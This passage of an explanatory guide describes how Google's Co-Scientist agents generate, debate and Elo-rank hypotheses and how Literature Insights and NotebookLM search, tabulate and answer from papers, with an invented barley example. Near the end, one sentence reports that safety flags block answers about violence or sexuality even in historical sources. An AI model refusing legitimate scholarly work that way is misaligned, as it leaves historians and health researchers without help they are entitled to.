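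## How the agents produce and rank hypotheses

During a run, Co-Scientist repeats a cycle of writing hypotheses, reviewing them, comparing them in pairs and revising the best ones many times. Google DeepMind divides the cycle into three phases, called generating, debating and evolving ideas, with two agents in each. The phases can overlap because the agents work in parallel. One agent may be writing new hypotheses while another is still reviewing the first batch.

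### The six agents and the supervisor

Google describes each agent in only a sentence or two. *Science Research Proposals Made to Order*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the 2025 version in more detail. The table combines these accounts, and some details may have changed since.

| Agent | What it receives | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The research goal, papers from web searches, feedback from Meta-review | Looks for testable assumptions, writes hypotheses and debates with itself to clarify vague statements | New hypotheses for review |
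| Proximity | The hypotheses written so far | Measures how similar they are and groups them | A map of related ideas, used to remove duplicates and arrange matches |
| Reflection | A hypothesis, feedback from Meta-review | Reviews it for correctness, quality, novelty and safety | A review, if the hypothesis survives |
| Ranking | Two hypotheses and their reviews | Simulates a debate between them and picks the better one | New ratings and a record of the debate |
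| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | Simplifies them, combines them or writes something very different | Revised hypotheses, which re-enter the cycle |
| Meta-review | All the reviews and debates | Looks for recurring patterns | Feedback for Generation and Reflection; the final proposal for the user |
| Supervisor | The research goal, statistics on the run's progress | Plans the steps, allocates computing power and assigns work | Tasks for the other agents; the decision to stop |

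The Supervisor manages a queue of tasks. In the 2025 version, it regularly counted the hypotheses the system had written and reviewed, then adjusted how often each agent ran. If only ten of 40 hypotheses had been reviewed, for example, it would make sense to run Reflection more often and Generation less. Google DeepMind now describes the Supervisor as a "freeform planner" that breaks the goal into steps and has the agents explore several lines of research at once.

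The Reflection agent first reads each hypothesis without searching the web and discards any that are obviously bad. It then compares the rest with the literature, splits each one into its assumptions and checks them. It also considers whether the hypothesis could explain observations from earlier studies. Finally, it simulates the proposed experiment by writing out what would probably happen. This produces no new data, but it can show that the experiment couldn't work.

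Meta-review lets the system improve during a run. Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents* (2026), an investment firm's account of a talk by Vivek Natarajan, explains that the debates are in ordinary language, so the system can summarise them and add the summaries to the agents' context. Context is the text a model reads before it answers. Adding to it doesn't retrain the underlying model, so there is no reason to expect a later run on a different goal to benefit.

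### One hypothesis through the cycle

The invented barley example from the previous section shows how these steps fit together. The group wants to know why variety A keeps more of its grain yield than variety B after ten dry days around flowering.

Generation searches for papers on water shortage at this stage. It finds that a shortage can make cereal pollen sterile and that developing pollen needs sugar from the anthers. It combines these findings into the hypothesis that variety A's pollen survives because its anthers store more sugar. In its debate with itself, it flags "more sugar" as vague because the amount changes from day to day. The revised hypothesis predicts that on the tenth day without water, variety A's anthers will contain more sugar than variety B's.

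Reflection finds no obvious mistake on a first reading. It would have discarded a proposal that variety A flowers earlier, because the group's goal states that both varieties flower on the same day. It then lists what would have to be true for the sugar hypothesis to work:

- Pollen needs sugar from the anthers to develop.
- A dry spell reduces the sugar in the anthers.
- Varieties of barley differ in how much sugar their anthers store.
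- Enough pollen dies in variety B to explain the difference in yield.

Suppose Reflection finds good evidence for the first two premises in wheat and rice, one relevant study for the third, and nothing for the fourth. The hypothesis stays under consideration, but Reflection notes the gap in its review.

Co-Scientist vets ideas before comparing them, as Meares explains in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (2026), so the storage idea enters the tournament only at this point. Proximity has found a closely related idea, that variety A moves sugar into its flowers faster, and Ranking compares the two. The storage idea wins because two people could test it in a greenhouse within six months, as the group asked, whereas tracking the movement of sugar would take special equipment. It then also beats the idea that variety A closes its leaf pores sooner.

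The Evolution agent now tries to improve on the top-ranked hypotheses. One new hypothesis combines them by proposing that variety A closes its leaf pores sooner, which keeps its anthers from drying out and so protects the pollen. It explains more but is easier to refute, because both parts have to be true. It goes back to the Reflection agent as a new hypothesis and has to win its own matches.

Meanwhile, Meta-review finds that many reviews criticise hypotheses for relying on studies of thale cress. It sends feedback for Generation to look for evidence from cereals and for Reflection to check for this problem in every review. When the Supervisor ends the run, Meta-review writes up the results. The sugar hypothesis ranks first, although no one has measured the sugar in any anthers.

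### The idea tournament

Google DeepMind says the tournament draws on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its systems for playing the board game Go and the video game StarCraft. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and reinforcing the moves that won. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but no such rule exists for comparing two hypotheses, so Co-Scientist's Ranking agent picks the winner and can be wrong.

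According to Air Street Press, Ranking scores the debates against a rubric that the system derives from the scientist's goal. The group's preferences therefore affect the ranking as well as the search. A true idea might lose because it would take two years to test. A user who wants to know which explanation is most likely, however hard it is to test, can say so in the goal.

Google DeepMind writes that Co-Scientist can explore "thousands of research directions", while Google Cloud's slide deck *Accelerate scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* refers to "dozens of ideas" entering the tournament. Both could be right if the system drops or merges most directions before the tournament.

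Comparing every pair of ideas would take a lot of computation, because fifty ideas make 1,225 pairs and the model has to write a debate for each match. The 2025 version reduced this by prioritizing matches between similar ideas and matches involving new or highly ranked ones. This is sensible because a new idea's rating is still mostly a guess, and the order at the top matters most to the user.

### How the Elo rating works

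The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo invented the rating to estimate the strength of chess players. Before each match, the system calculates an expected score from the difference between the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_other − R_own) / 400))

Here R_own is the idea's current rating and R_other is its opponent's. E is between 0 and 1, and equally rated opponents each have an expected score of 0.5. After the match, the rating changes according to the result:

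New rating = R_own + K × (S − E)

S is the actual score, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is the most points a rating can change in one match. These are the standard formulas. Google's posts and help page don't give K or a new idea's starting rating, so the numbers below are illustrative.

An upset changes the ratings more than a predictable result does. Suppose K is 32 and an idea rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400. The lower-rated idea's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while its opponent falls to 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

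The winner gains as many points as the loser gives up, so if every idea starts at 1200 and none leaves the tournament, the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of how good the ideas are. A high rating shows only that the Ranking agent preferred an idea to the others in the same pool. In the example above, a 200-point lead means that the agent would be expected to choose the higher-rated idea in about 76% of matches, not that the idea has a 76% chance of being true. Both ideas might be false, or both mechanisms might contribute to variety A's yield.

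This is also why users can't compare ratings between runs, even runs with the same goal. The sugar hypothesis might reach 1400 against weak competition in one run and only 1250 against stronger ideas in the next, although it hasn't changed.

Ratings also depend on how many matches an idea has played. With K at 32, an idea that enters late at 1200 and wins three matches in a row against opponents rated 1200 reaches only about 1246, so it may rank below an older idea that it would beat. Google doesn't mention match counts among a report's contents, which is another reason to read past the top few ideas.

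*Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a different system for finding scientific mechanisms, argues that Co-Scientist searches for the text its internal judge scores highest, without calculating how probable the data would be under each mechanism. A statistical model of the barley trial might predict, for example, that the leaf-pore mechanism alone would give variety A only 60% of its normal yield. The observed 80% would then count against that explanation by an amount that can be calculated. Co-Scientist also writes experimental protocols without computing which experiment would best separate the competing explanations. The statistical approach, however, needs a mathematical model and suitable data, which researchers often lack when they are still looking for ideas.

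### Checking claims against papers and databases

Google DeepMind says the heavy use of resources for verification helps the system push for novelty while keeping its ideas robust and testable. These aims are in tension because a false premise can slip in more easily the further a hypothesis departs from published work.

Checking deserves so much effort because the chances of error in each premise add up. Suppose a hypothesis depends on five premises, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If careful checking raises each premise to 98%, that chance rises to about 90%. A language model can write a new hypothesis in seconds, but verifying one means finding and reading evidence for every premise. A laboratory can lose months if a false premise gets through.

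Co-Scientist has three main sources for these checks:

- **Web search** finds papers and other pages on any subject. It is the most flexible source and also the least uniform, since the results can include anything from a careful review article to a weak study.
- **ChEMBL** records how drug-like molecules act on biological targets. It can help confirm that a drug blocks a certain protein, and at what concentration.
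- **UniProt** describes proteins, including their sequences and known functions. It can show whether a protein belongs to the family that a hypothesis assumes.

Google is also testing AlphaFold, its model for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins, in select research collaborations. A structure could show, for instance, whether a protein has a pocket where a drug might bind. A user's Hypothesis Generation run may not include AlphaFold, however, and predicted structures are weaker evidence than measured ones.

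ChEMBL would be nearly useless to the barley group. UniProt might describe the proteins that transport sugar in barley, but evidence on anthers during a dry spell would have to come from papers.

Natarajan said in his talk that nothing in the system's basic structure is specific to biology and that its specialised knowledge comes from the tools it uses during a run. The two databases Google names both cover molecular life science, so a psychologist or a geologist can probably expect most of the checking to depend on web search. Google Cloud's slides list a company's internal data as a third kind of input, alongside publications and scientific databases. An organisation with years of unpublished experiments could gain a lot from this, because its data may include failed experiments that never reached a journal.

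### Google's evaluations from February 2025

When Google presented the system in 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan reported three evaluations of the whole system, apart from the laboratory work. The evaluations tested whether higher Elo ratings correspond to more correct answers, whether more computation raises the ratings, and whether experts like the results.

For the first evaluation, Google used questions with known answers from the "diamond" set of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The team grouped Co-Scientist's responses by Elo rating and calculated each group's average accuracy, with responses from Gemini 2.0 as a reference. Higher-rated responses were more likely to be correct, but Gottweis and Natarajan don't give the size of the correlation in the text.

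The result is good evidence that the rating isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it works for open research questions. Experts already know the answers to GPQA questions, and a model can often recognise a right answer from its training. With an open research question, nobody knows the answer, and the correct hypothesis may look strange beside the published work. Google also warns in the chart's caption that the rating is "not based on an independent ground truth".

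The second evaluation used 15 open research goals. Seven experts chose the goals from their own fields and supplied their best guesses at the solutions. The team then tracked the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypothesis and of its top ten as the system worked longer on each goal. Both ratings rose and eventually passed those of the other AI models and the experts' unassisted guesses. Using more computing power while a model works on an answer, instead of during training, is called test-time compute scaling.

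Ratings can rise without the hypotheses improving. When all hypotheses start with the same rating, the best ones rise above the average as they play more matches, even if their text doesn't change. Writing more hypotheses also gives the system more chances to produce one that it rates highly. The comparison with other models addresses part of this problem, provided that their answers took part in enough of the same matches, but the larger problem remains that Co-Scientist was scoring its own work. The experts' guesses may have been at a further disadvantage if they were brief notes compared with proposals that the system had refined for hours.

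In the third evaluation, experts judged results for 11 of the 15 goals. They rated Co-Scientist's results as having more potential for novelty and impact than those of the other models, and preferred them overall. Their preferences also seemed to agree with the Elo ratings. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small, but don't give average scores or margins of error in the text, or say whether the experts knew which system had written each proposal. This evaluation is the most relevant of the three to a researcher choosing a tool, though it still measures how promising proposals look before testing.

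Gemini 2.0 is the only comparison model that Gottweis and Natarajan name in the text of their post. They describe the others as "state-of-the-art agentic and reasoning models", so readers can't tell exactly which models Co-Scientist beat. All of them date from February 2025 or earlier. The results suggest that the tournament improved on what Gemini could do alone at that time, but they don't show that Hypothesis Generation is better than a current model with web access and a well-written prompt.

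### Newer comparisons

Later work has tested similar systems with much newer models. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks, drawn from 244 papers and 150 datasets, in which an AI system must propose a mechanism from observational data. It compares general-purpose agents with two systems built for science, AI-Scientist-v2 and AutoDiscovery, to see whether specialised workflows help. The benchmark doesn't test Co-Scientist, but its design would suit that system.

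Both scientific systems run on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark also scores empty hypotheses and hypotheses that belong to a different task, which shows how many points a system could get without a relevant idea. Google's 2025 post describes no such control. Such comparisons are rare partly because they take a lot of computation. AutoDiscovery needed an average of about 112 language model calls per task, and it was tested on only 40 of the benchmark's 300 tasks.

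In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) looked at whether a more elaborate system gives better results. They work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, and built a simple multi-agent system called Albert. In one test, Albert had to mix 40 simulated compounds into the best possible material while paying for each experiment after the first 15. They tried four versions: a basic one, one that could write code, one that could remember strategies from earlier attempts, and one that could do both. They ran each version 50 times per model.

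The additions brought "surprisingly little automatic benefit". Code helped when the model wrote a useful optimiser, but some attempts used up their budget on debugging or on needlessly complicated programs. More searching sometimes helped. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it needed about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

In another test, Albert had to discover the hidden rules of five simulated worlds whose science differs from Earth's. Its performance rose sharply with the newest models, even though the system's structure stayed the same. This suggests that replacing Gemini 2.0 with a later version may have changed Co-Scientist's results more than any redesign of its agents. The comparison is indirect because Albert doesn't rank ideas in a tournament. Albert can also run simulated experiments and learn from the results, whereas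 the cycle described above works only with text and existing data.

Google has begun to work on that last limitation. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to experiments, including a partly automated reactor for making thin materials. The system can then count a failed experiment against a hypothesis before ranking it again. Google's instructions for Hypothesis Generation don't mention a similar connection, so Labs users have to supply the experimental results themselves.

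### Where the cycle can fail

The agents check one another's work, but they all depend on Gemini, so they can miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of false premises and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss the same false premise less than 1% of the time. If they share the same gap in knowledge, all three will still miss close to 20%. Web search helps by bringing in outside information, but the model has to identify a possible gap before it can search for the right thing. A colleague or another company's model is more likely to catch an error that Gemini consistently makes.

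In pairwise comparisons, language models can favour whichever answer comes first, regardless of its content. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes another multi-agent system, which addresses this by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Google doesn't say in its public descriptions whether Co-Scientist does the same. Asking a model for a verdict also may not be the best way to rank hypotheses. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports better rankings from scores computed from a model's internal probabilities.

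Good judgement wouldn't help if the literature were incomplete. Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that in the test on bacterial gene transfer, Co-Scientist drew on earlier open access papers, which anyone can read for free. If the system still depends mainly on such papers, it may miss important results behind paywalls. It also can't find unpublished experiments, which are often the ones that failed. The barley group might receive a confident proposal that three other laboratories have already tried without success.

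Published papers can also be wrong. If an early study measured the sugar in anthers badly and five later papers cited its result without repeating the measurement, a search would find six papers that appear to agree. A user who clicked on all six citations would confirm that the papers exist and support the claim, but would have to trace the claim to the first study to find that it rests on a single measurement.

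Natarajan acknowledged in the talk that Co-Scientist's successes so far have been in biology, where a large unread literature contains useful clues. He considers chemistry harder for the system, and mathematics and physics harder still, because they depend more on long chains of reasoning than on wide reading. These limits apply to Co-Scientist's method, not to AI in those subjects generally. A researcher outside biology has less reason to trust a high rating, and could first test the system on a problem whose answer is known but too recent for the model to have learned. The answer must also be absent from the web, or Co-Scientist would find it there.

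The ideas can also become too similar. Evolution builds on the winners, and its new versions may win for the same reasons as the originals. After several rounds, the barley group's top ten might include six variations on sugar in the anthers. All six would fail if pollen survival turned out to be the same in both varieties, even though having so many in the top ten would look like strong support for the theory. Meta-review could make this worse by turning a preference the reviewers share into advice for the whole system.

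Three of the agents' functions are meant to keep the hypotheses varied. Proximity removes duplicates, Evolution writes some ideas that are very different from the rest, and Meta-review steers Generation away from repeating itself. Google's posts include no measure of diversity, so it is hard to tell from them how well this works. Users can check their own report by noting the main premise of each leading idea. If six of the ten share one premise, the group should test that premise first. Guan and colleagues' study of liver scarring shows the value of testing ideas that differ. They report that two of the three types of drug the system suggested reduced scarring in lab-grown tissue, while the third did not.

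## How Literature Insights finds, tabulates and discusses papers

Google has published step-by-step instructions for Hypothesis Generation but apparently not for Literature Insights. NotebookLM's documentation fills some of the gaps, though NotebookLM and Literature Insights may not share every feature.

### What the search covers

Google Labs describes the search as "comprehensive", but Google hasn't published enough information for researchers to judge this. It doesn't name the index the tool searches, say whether the tool reads full texts or only abstracts, or give the maximum number of papers in a table. Google writes in its usage policy that the Labs experiments can analyse "publicly available" literature, which could mean everything journals have published or only the papers anyone can read for free.

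*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five other AI tools could find the articles found for a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A manual search for that review had turned up 102 articles that use the term. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for writing research reports from web searches, reported 35 articles but named only 16.

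The benchmark is hard because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing, and few researchers would mind if a tool left those out. But the tools also did poorly on the 18 articles that discuss it in substance, finding between 4 and 12 of them.

Limited access to paywalled papers explains much of the shortfall. Al Kalbani and colleagues signed in to a university library and reran two of the tools, both coding agents that work through the user's own browser. OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Google hasn't mentioned any way to connect a library subscription to Literature Insights. Until it does, users should assume that the tool may retrieve only the abstract of a paywalled paper, or miss the paper altogether.

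Searching abstracts instead of full texts can miss even more papers. For the phrase "Spanish plume", Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Older papers can also be hard to find. The journal *Weather* provides its articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. The five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

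A group can test Literature Insights by listing ten papers it already knows and checking how many the search returns. The list should include an old paper, one behind a paywall, and one that mentions the topic only in its body text. If the tool finds six, it probably misses more than 40% of the relevant papers, because the papers a group already knows tend to be the easiest to find.

For a formal review, a tool like Literature Insights can only supplement a conventional search. Educators Technology (2026), a website for teachers, recommends finding and screening papers in academic databases before opening NotebookLM. It also recommends recording the database, date, search terms and filters for each search, as well as how many results it returned and how many the researcher kept. Another researcher can then use the record to repeat the search. Google hasn't said whether Literature Insights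 shows the queries it ran, so users may not be able to report them.

### Google Scholar Labs and independent alternatives

Google has another AI search tool for papers, Google Scholar Labs, and more is known about how it works. It is separate from the Google Labs experiments and opened to a limited number of users on 18 November 2025. It breaks a question into its main topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for each, and explains how the papers it selects address the question. In the launch post, Google (2025) used the example of how caffeine affects short-term memory, for which the tool might look for papers on caffeine intake, memory retention and differences between age groups.

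The explanations come from an article's full text if it is available, according to a Google Scholar spokesperson quoted by InfoDocket (2025), a news site for librarians. Publishers often let Google index papers that readers must pay for. Aaron Tay, head of data services at the library of Singapore Management University, considers this one of the tool's main advantages. Tay (2025) also cites an estimate of 389 million records for Google Scholar, compared with 80 to 90 million for Scopus or Web of Science.

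Tay tested when Scholar Labs stops searching. It runs about ten versions of the query, seems to combine the results into one list, and checks each paper in order for relevance. It pauses after finding ten relevant papers, and the user can ask for more. It almost always stops for good after finding 50 relevant papers or evaluating 300 results, whichever comes first, so it can miss relevant papers further down the list.

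These limits make the tool unsuitable as the only search for a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant study. Tay cites a study of ordinary Google Scholar. Of the papers used in a set of systematic reviews, 97.2% were in the index, but searching by topic found only 46.4%. Literature Insights could also miss relevant papers, even if it searches all of Google Scholar.

Google has since opened Scholar Labs to everyone with a Google account and released an updated version in English, so the stopping points may have changed. Google Scholar has also added "Quick read" links, which open a short presentation of what a paper reports about the user's query, the methods behind it and the caveats. The links appear only for papers the user can access, including those in some subscribed journals.

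Tay notes in *Scholar Labs Early Review* that Scholar Labs judges papers one at a time and doesn't try to synthesise them. A researcher could therefore use Scholar Labs to find papers and NotebookLM to compare them. This takes more work than Literature Insights, since the researcher has to download the papers and add them to a notebook, but the researcher then knows which full texts the model has.

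Independent tools include two free ones that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offers under the name Asta. One finds papers and the other answers questions from them, and both use Semantic Scholar, the institute's own database. Undermind and Consensus also search the literature with AI, but according to Tay such tools typically have only abstracts and open-access full texts. A second tool is most useful if it uses a different index, because it is then less likely to miss the same papers.

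### The comparison table

Kohli and Matias describe the columns of the Literature Insights table as "custom, searchable attributes", so a user can, for example, add a column for sample size and search within it. They say the table is for "side-by-side analysis", which suggests that each paper has its own row.

NotebookLM already had a similar feature, Data Tables, which Google's *Organize your insights with Data Tables in NotebookLM* (2025) announced on 18 December 2025. It builds tables from a notebook's sources, and users can export them to Google Sheets. The announcement suggested using it to compare clinical trials by year, sample size and statistics. Paying subscribers got Data Tables first, and Google planned to release the feature to all users within weeks. Anyone still waiting for access to Literature Insights can use Data Tables for much of the same work with papers they have collected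 themselves.

Google may be planning a more specialised version. In June 2026, TestingCatalog's *Google tests literature review matrix tool for NotebookLM* reported on an unreleased "Lit Review" feature that would arrange uploaded sources in a grid, perhaps by theme, argument or method.

In the invented barley example from the previous sections, the top hypothesis was that variety A's pollen survives a dry spell because its anthers store more sugar. Suppose the group uses Literature Insights to see what other researchers have measured. The tool finds five papers, also invented, and splits the result into two columns, one for each part of the hypothesis.

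| Paper | Sample size | Method | Sugar in the anthers | Living pollen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 plants, 2 varieties | Greenhouse, 10 days without water | Down 40% | Down 35% |
| 2 | 24 plants, 1 variety | Greenhouse, 7 days without water | Down 30% | |
| 3 | 200 plants, 10 varieties | Field with a rain shelter, 10 days without water | | Down 20% to 60%, depending on variety |
| 4 | 36 plants, 2 varieties | Growth chamber, 5 days without water | Up 25% | No change |
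| 5 | | Greenhouse, 10 days without water | Down 35% | |

The choice of columns determines what the group can see. With a single column called "Result", paper 3 would have had an entry about pollen and paper 2 an entry about sugar, and neither row would have looked incomplete. A narrowly defined column, such as "Percentage change in sugar per anther, compared with watered plants", is also more likely to produce comparable entries than one called "sugar".

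### What an empty cell can mean

Google's policy lists finding "research gaps and contradictions" among the uses of the Labs experiments. In the example, the most interesting gap is in paper 3, which compares ten varieties and finds that some lose three times as much pollen as others, but the table shows no sugar measurements for it. Papers 1 and 4 measured both sugar and pollen, but in only two varieties each. None of the five papers seems to have tested whether the varieties with the most sugar in their anthers also keep the most pollen alive, so the group may have found an experiment worth doing.

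But the cell could be empty for other reasons:

- **The tool missed the value.** Paper 3 may report sugar in a table, a figure or a supplementary file that the tool didn't read.
- **The paper uses different words.** Its authors may have written "soluble carbohydrates" instead of "sugar".
- **The search missed a paper.** A sixth study may have measured both in many varieties, in a journal that the tool can't read.

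The first of these has caused serious errors elsewhere. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate programs that generate text, used a language model to extract data from papers and had researchers in the field check a sample of 90. When listing detailed comparisons, people found an average of 13.86 data points per paper and the model found 4.31. The authors traced the problem to the software that converted the PDFs to text, which lost most of the tables before the model could read them, so a better model wouldn't have helped. Average scores mentioned in the running text survived.

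Google hasn't described how Literature Insights reads tables in PDFs. The barley group could check by asking the tool for a number that appears only in a table in one of the group's papers.

The empty sample size for paper 5, however, can't be a gap in research, because every experiment has a sample size. Either the tool missed the number or the paper doesn't report it, and opening the paper would show which. If the tool missed a sample size, which most papers state plainly, it may also have missed the pollen results in the same row.

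### What a contradictory cell can mean

Paper 4 contradicts the others, reporting that sugar rose by 25%. The disagreement could be real, because the plants in Paper 4 went without water for only five days, and anthers might store extra sugar at first and run short later. The group could test this by measuring sugar every two days to see when it starts to fall.

The difference might also come from the units. Suppose paper 4 measured sugar per gram of fresh tissue and the others measured it per anther. If anthers lose a fifth of their weight as water during a dry spell, the sugar in each gram rises by 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), although each anther contains as much sugar as before. The numbers in the table would all be correct but not comparable. Or the tool may have copied a figure for leaves into the column for anthers.

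To tell these apart, the group has to read the passage the number came from. Slashdot's software listing, *Gemini for Science Description*, describes the tables in Literature Insights as linked to the original evidence. Google's launch post doesn't mention such links, but its product page describes the new shared workbench for the Labs experiments as built around provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. Google also offers Dataset Curator, released for Antigravity in December 2026, which extracts traceable data from papers, according to *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026).

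A link makes checking faster but doesn't replace it. *TASCopilot* (2026) presents an assistant for physicists who study materials with neutron beams. The assistant extracts values from papers and stores the quotation behind each one. *TASCopilot* points out that a quotation shows only that the text is in the paper, and that a person still has to judge whether it supports the value. After reviewers checked the first results, the developers rewrote the instructions to the model. In a new random sample of 60 extracted records, a reviewer found no value that was wrong, too vague or unsupported.

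This suggests that a model can extract data very accurately when experts have refined the instructions for one kind of paper. But the sample was small, and finding no errors in 60 records doesn't rule out a true error rate of up to about 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would have no errors about one time in 20. In a table of 50 papers and five columns, 5% would mean about a dozen wrong cells. The check also covered only values the model had extracted, so it couldn't reveal values the model had missed.

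A group that can't check every cell in a large table can check the ones its decision depends on. For the barley group, these are the empty sugar cell in paper 3 and the rise in paper 4. To check the empty cell, the group should search the full text and supplement of paper 3 for "carbohydrate", "sucrose" and "starch". It should then look through the papers that cite paper 3, since anyone who had measured sugar in those ten varieties would probably have cited the pollen results. If it still finds nothing, the gap is much more likely to be real, though another laboratory may have run the experiment without publishing it.

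### Asking questions about the papers

The chat in Literature Insights answers from the papers in the user's collection, which Kohli and Matias call a "curated corpus". They don't describe the process in detail, but Google's help page for NotebookLM explains the basic method. When a notebook contains many sources, NotebookLM first retrieves the information most relevant to the question and then builds its answer from that.

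This general technique is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system works as follows:

1. The system divides each paper into passages.
2. It compares the user's question with the passages and selects those that seem closest in meaning.
3. It gives the selected passages to the language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and attaches a link to the passage behind each statement.

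The model therefore may not read every paper in full for each question. Suppose the barley group asks, "Does sugar in the anthers fall during a dry spell?" The system retrieves passages from papers 1, 2 and 5, which all use the word "sugar", but overlooks paper 4, which uses the phrase "soluble carbohydrates in reproductive tissue". It answers that sugar falls and gives three accurate citations. A user who checked every link would not discover that the answer omits the only study with a contrary result.

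The table can help catch this, because it should have an entry for every paper. Counting rows in the table is therefore a better way to answer questions about the whole collection, such as how many studies found a fall. The chat works better for questions about one or two papers. Google recommends clear and specific questions because they help NotebookLM find the right passages. The group could ask, "How did paper 4 measure carbohydrates, and in which part of the flower?" It could also ask directly for evidence that sugar stays the same or rises.

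NotebookLM sometimes can't answer a question because the information is missing from the sources or the question is unclear. Language in a source can also trigger a safety flag and block an answer, for example if it concerns violence or sexuality, even in a historical context. Historians of war and sexual health researchers may run into this more often than others. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the papers contain no answer.

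Google says on its help page that it doesn't use people's data to train NotebookLM unless they give feedback, in which case it may review their questions, uploads and answers. It rules out both human review and training for Google Workspace and Workspace for Education users. The page doesn't mention Literature Insights, so these promises may not cover an unpublished manuscript added there.

### The 2026 upgrades to NotebookLM

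In June 2026, Google moved NotebookLM to Gemini 3.5 and gave it the ability to run code. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, give the example of an analyst who combines data from several countries in conflicting formats. NotebookLM can search the web for background, write code to analyse the data, and present the results as charts and a PDF report.

Code makes calculations more reliable, because a language model can get the arithmetic wrong when it writes out an average as text, while a program will calculate it correctly from the numbers it receives. But if the barley group asked for the average change in sugar across its table, a program would combine figures per gram with figures per anther, and the average would be meaningless even though the arithmetic was correct.

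NotebookLM can use Google Search to find new sources, and the user decides which results to keep. However, a general web search isn't the same as a search of the scientific literature.

By mid-July Google was preparing to extend the code feature to all Pro subscribers on the web. It hasn't said whether Literature Insights received the same upgrades.

### Reports, slides and other outputs

The table below compares the outputs that Kohli and Matias name for Literature Insights with NotebookLM's longer list. Google Labs gives a similar list for Literature Insights and adds "and more", but doesn't say what else there is. Neither Literature Insights list includes charts. An infographic may contain a chart, but Google hasn't promised that Literature Insights can plot the values in a table, map which papers cite each other, or produce the standard diagrams of a systematic review.

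| Output | Literature Insights | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison table | Yes, with custom columns | Yes, with export to Google Sheets |
| Report | Yes | Yes, including PDF and Word files |
| Slide deck | Yes | Yes, including PowerPoint files |
| Infographic | Yes | Yes |
| Audio and video overviews | Yes | Yes |
| Charts and data visualisations | Not listed | Yes, as PNG or SVG images |
| Spreadsheets and data files | Not listed | Yes, as Excel, CSV or JSON files |
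| Mind maps | Not listed | Yes |

Google has kept adding formats to NotebookLM since renaming it Gemini Notebook. In September, TestingCatalog's *Gemini Notebook adds Voice Chats and Interactive Reports* (2026) reported on spoken conversations based on the user's sources. In November, Sood's *Gemini Notebook's flashcards just got a lot better for studies* (2026) noted that the tool could also turn research materials into interactive websites. Most of these additions are for students, and a researcher comparing papers will probably get more from the spreadsheet export.

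The visual formats need particular care. Tay found in late 2025 that NotebookLM's slide decks redrew a paper's tables and figures instead of reproducing them. He also warned that people had found errors in its infographics, including in formulas. A redrawn graph may look like the original but have a bar at the wrong height. If the barley group wanted to show the pollen results for all ten varieties in paper 3, it should copy the original figure, with permission if necessary, or plot the published numbers itself.

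Audio and video overviews are harder to check than a written report because a listener can't easily stop at each claim and open the source. They are a pleasant way to get a first impression of a paper or to decide whether to read it.

### Tests of NotebookLM's accuracy

Google reports that the June 2026 version of NotebookLM won more than 65% of side-by-side comparisons with the previous version on average, where 50% would mean no difference. It won 69.9% for analysing large documents and 78.2% for finding and using web sources. These are substantial improvements, but a win rate doesn't measure how often answers are wrong, because the better of two answers may still contain a mistake.

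Al Kalbani and colleagues provide a more useful test for researchers. They gave NotebookLM, Codex and Claude Code the PDFs of all 102 articles in the Spanish plume review, so access was no longer a problem. They used NotebookLM on the Google AI Pro plan. NotebookLM doesn't show its model version, so they give it as Gemini 3.5, based on Google's announcement.

The first task was to decide whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it in passing. All three tools identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Only about a fifth to a third of the articles that each tool labelled substantial were therefore correctly labelled. A researcher who used these labels to decide what to read would not have missed any substantial articles, but would have saved much less time than expected.

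Filling in a table column on how relevant or important each paper is requires the kind of judgement that the tools got wrong. Researchers can make that judgement themselves if the column instead quotes the sentence in which the authors state their main result.

For the second task, each tool wrote a synthesis of the literature based on ten questions. Two experts scored the texts without knowing which tool wrote each one, and found them largely accurate but with little insight. All three tools then suggested future research topics broader than the Spanish plume itself, and two of them came close to the proposals in the human-written review. This modestly supports using such tools to look for research gaps, at least when they have the full text of every relevant paper.

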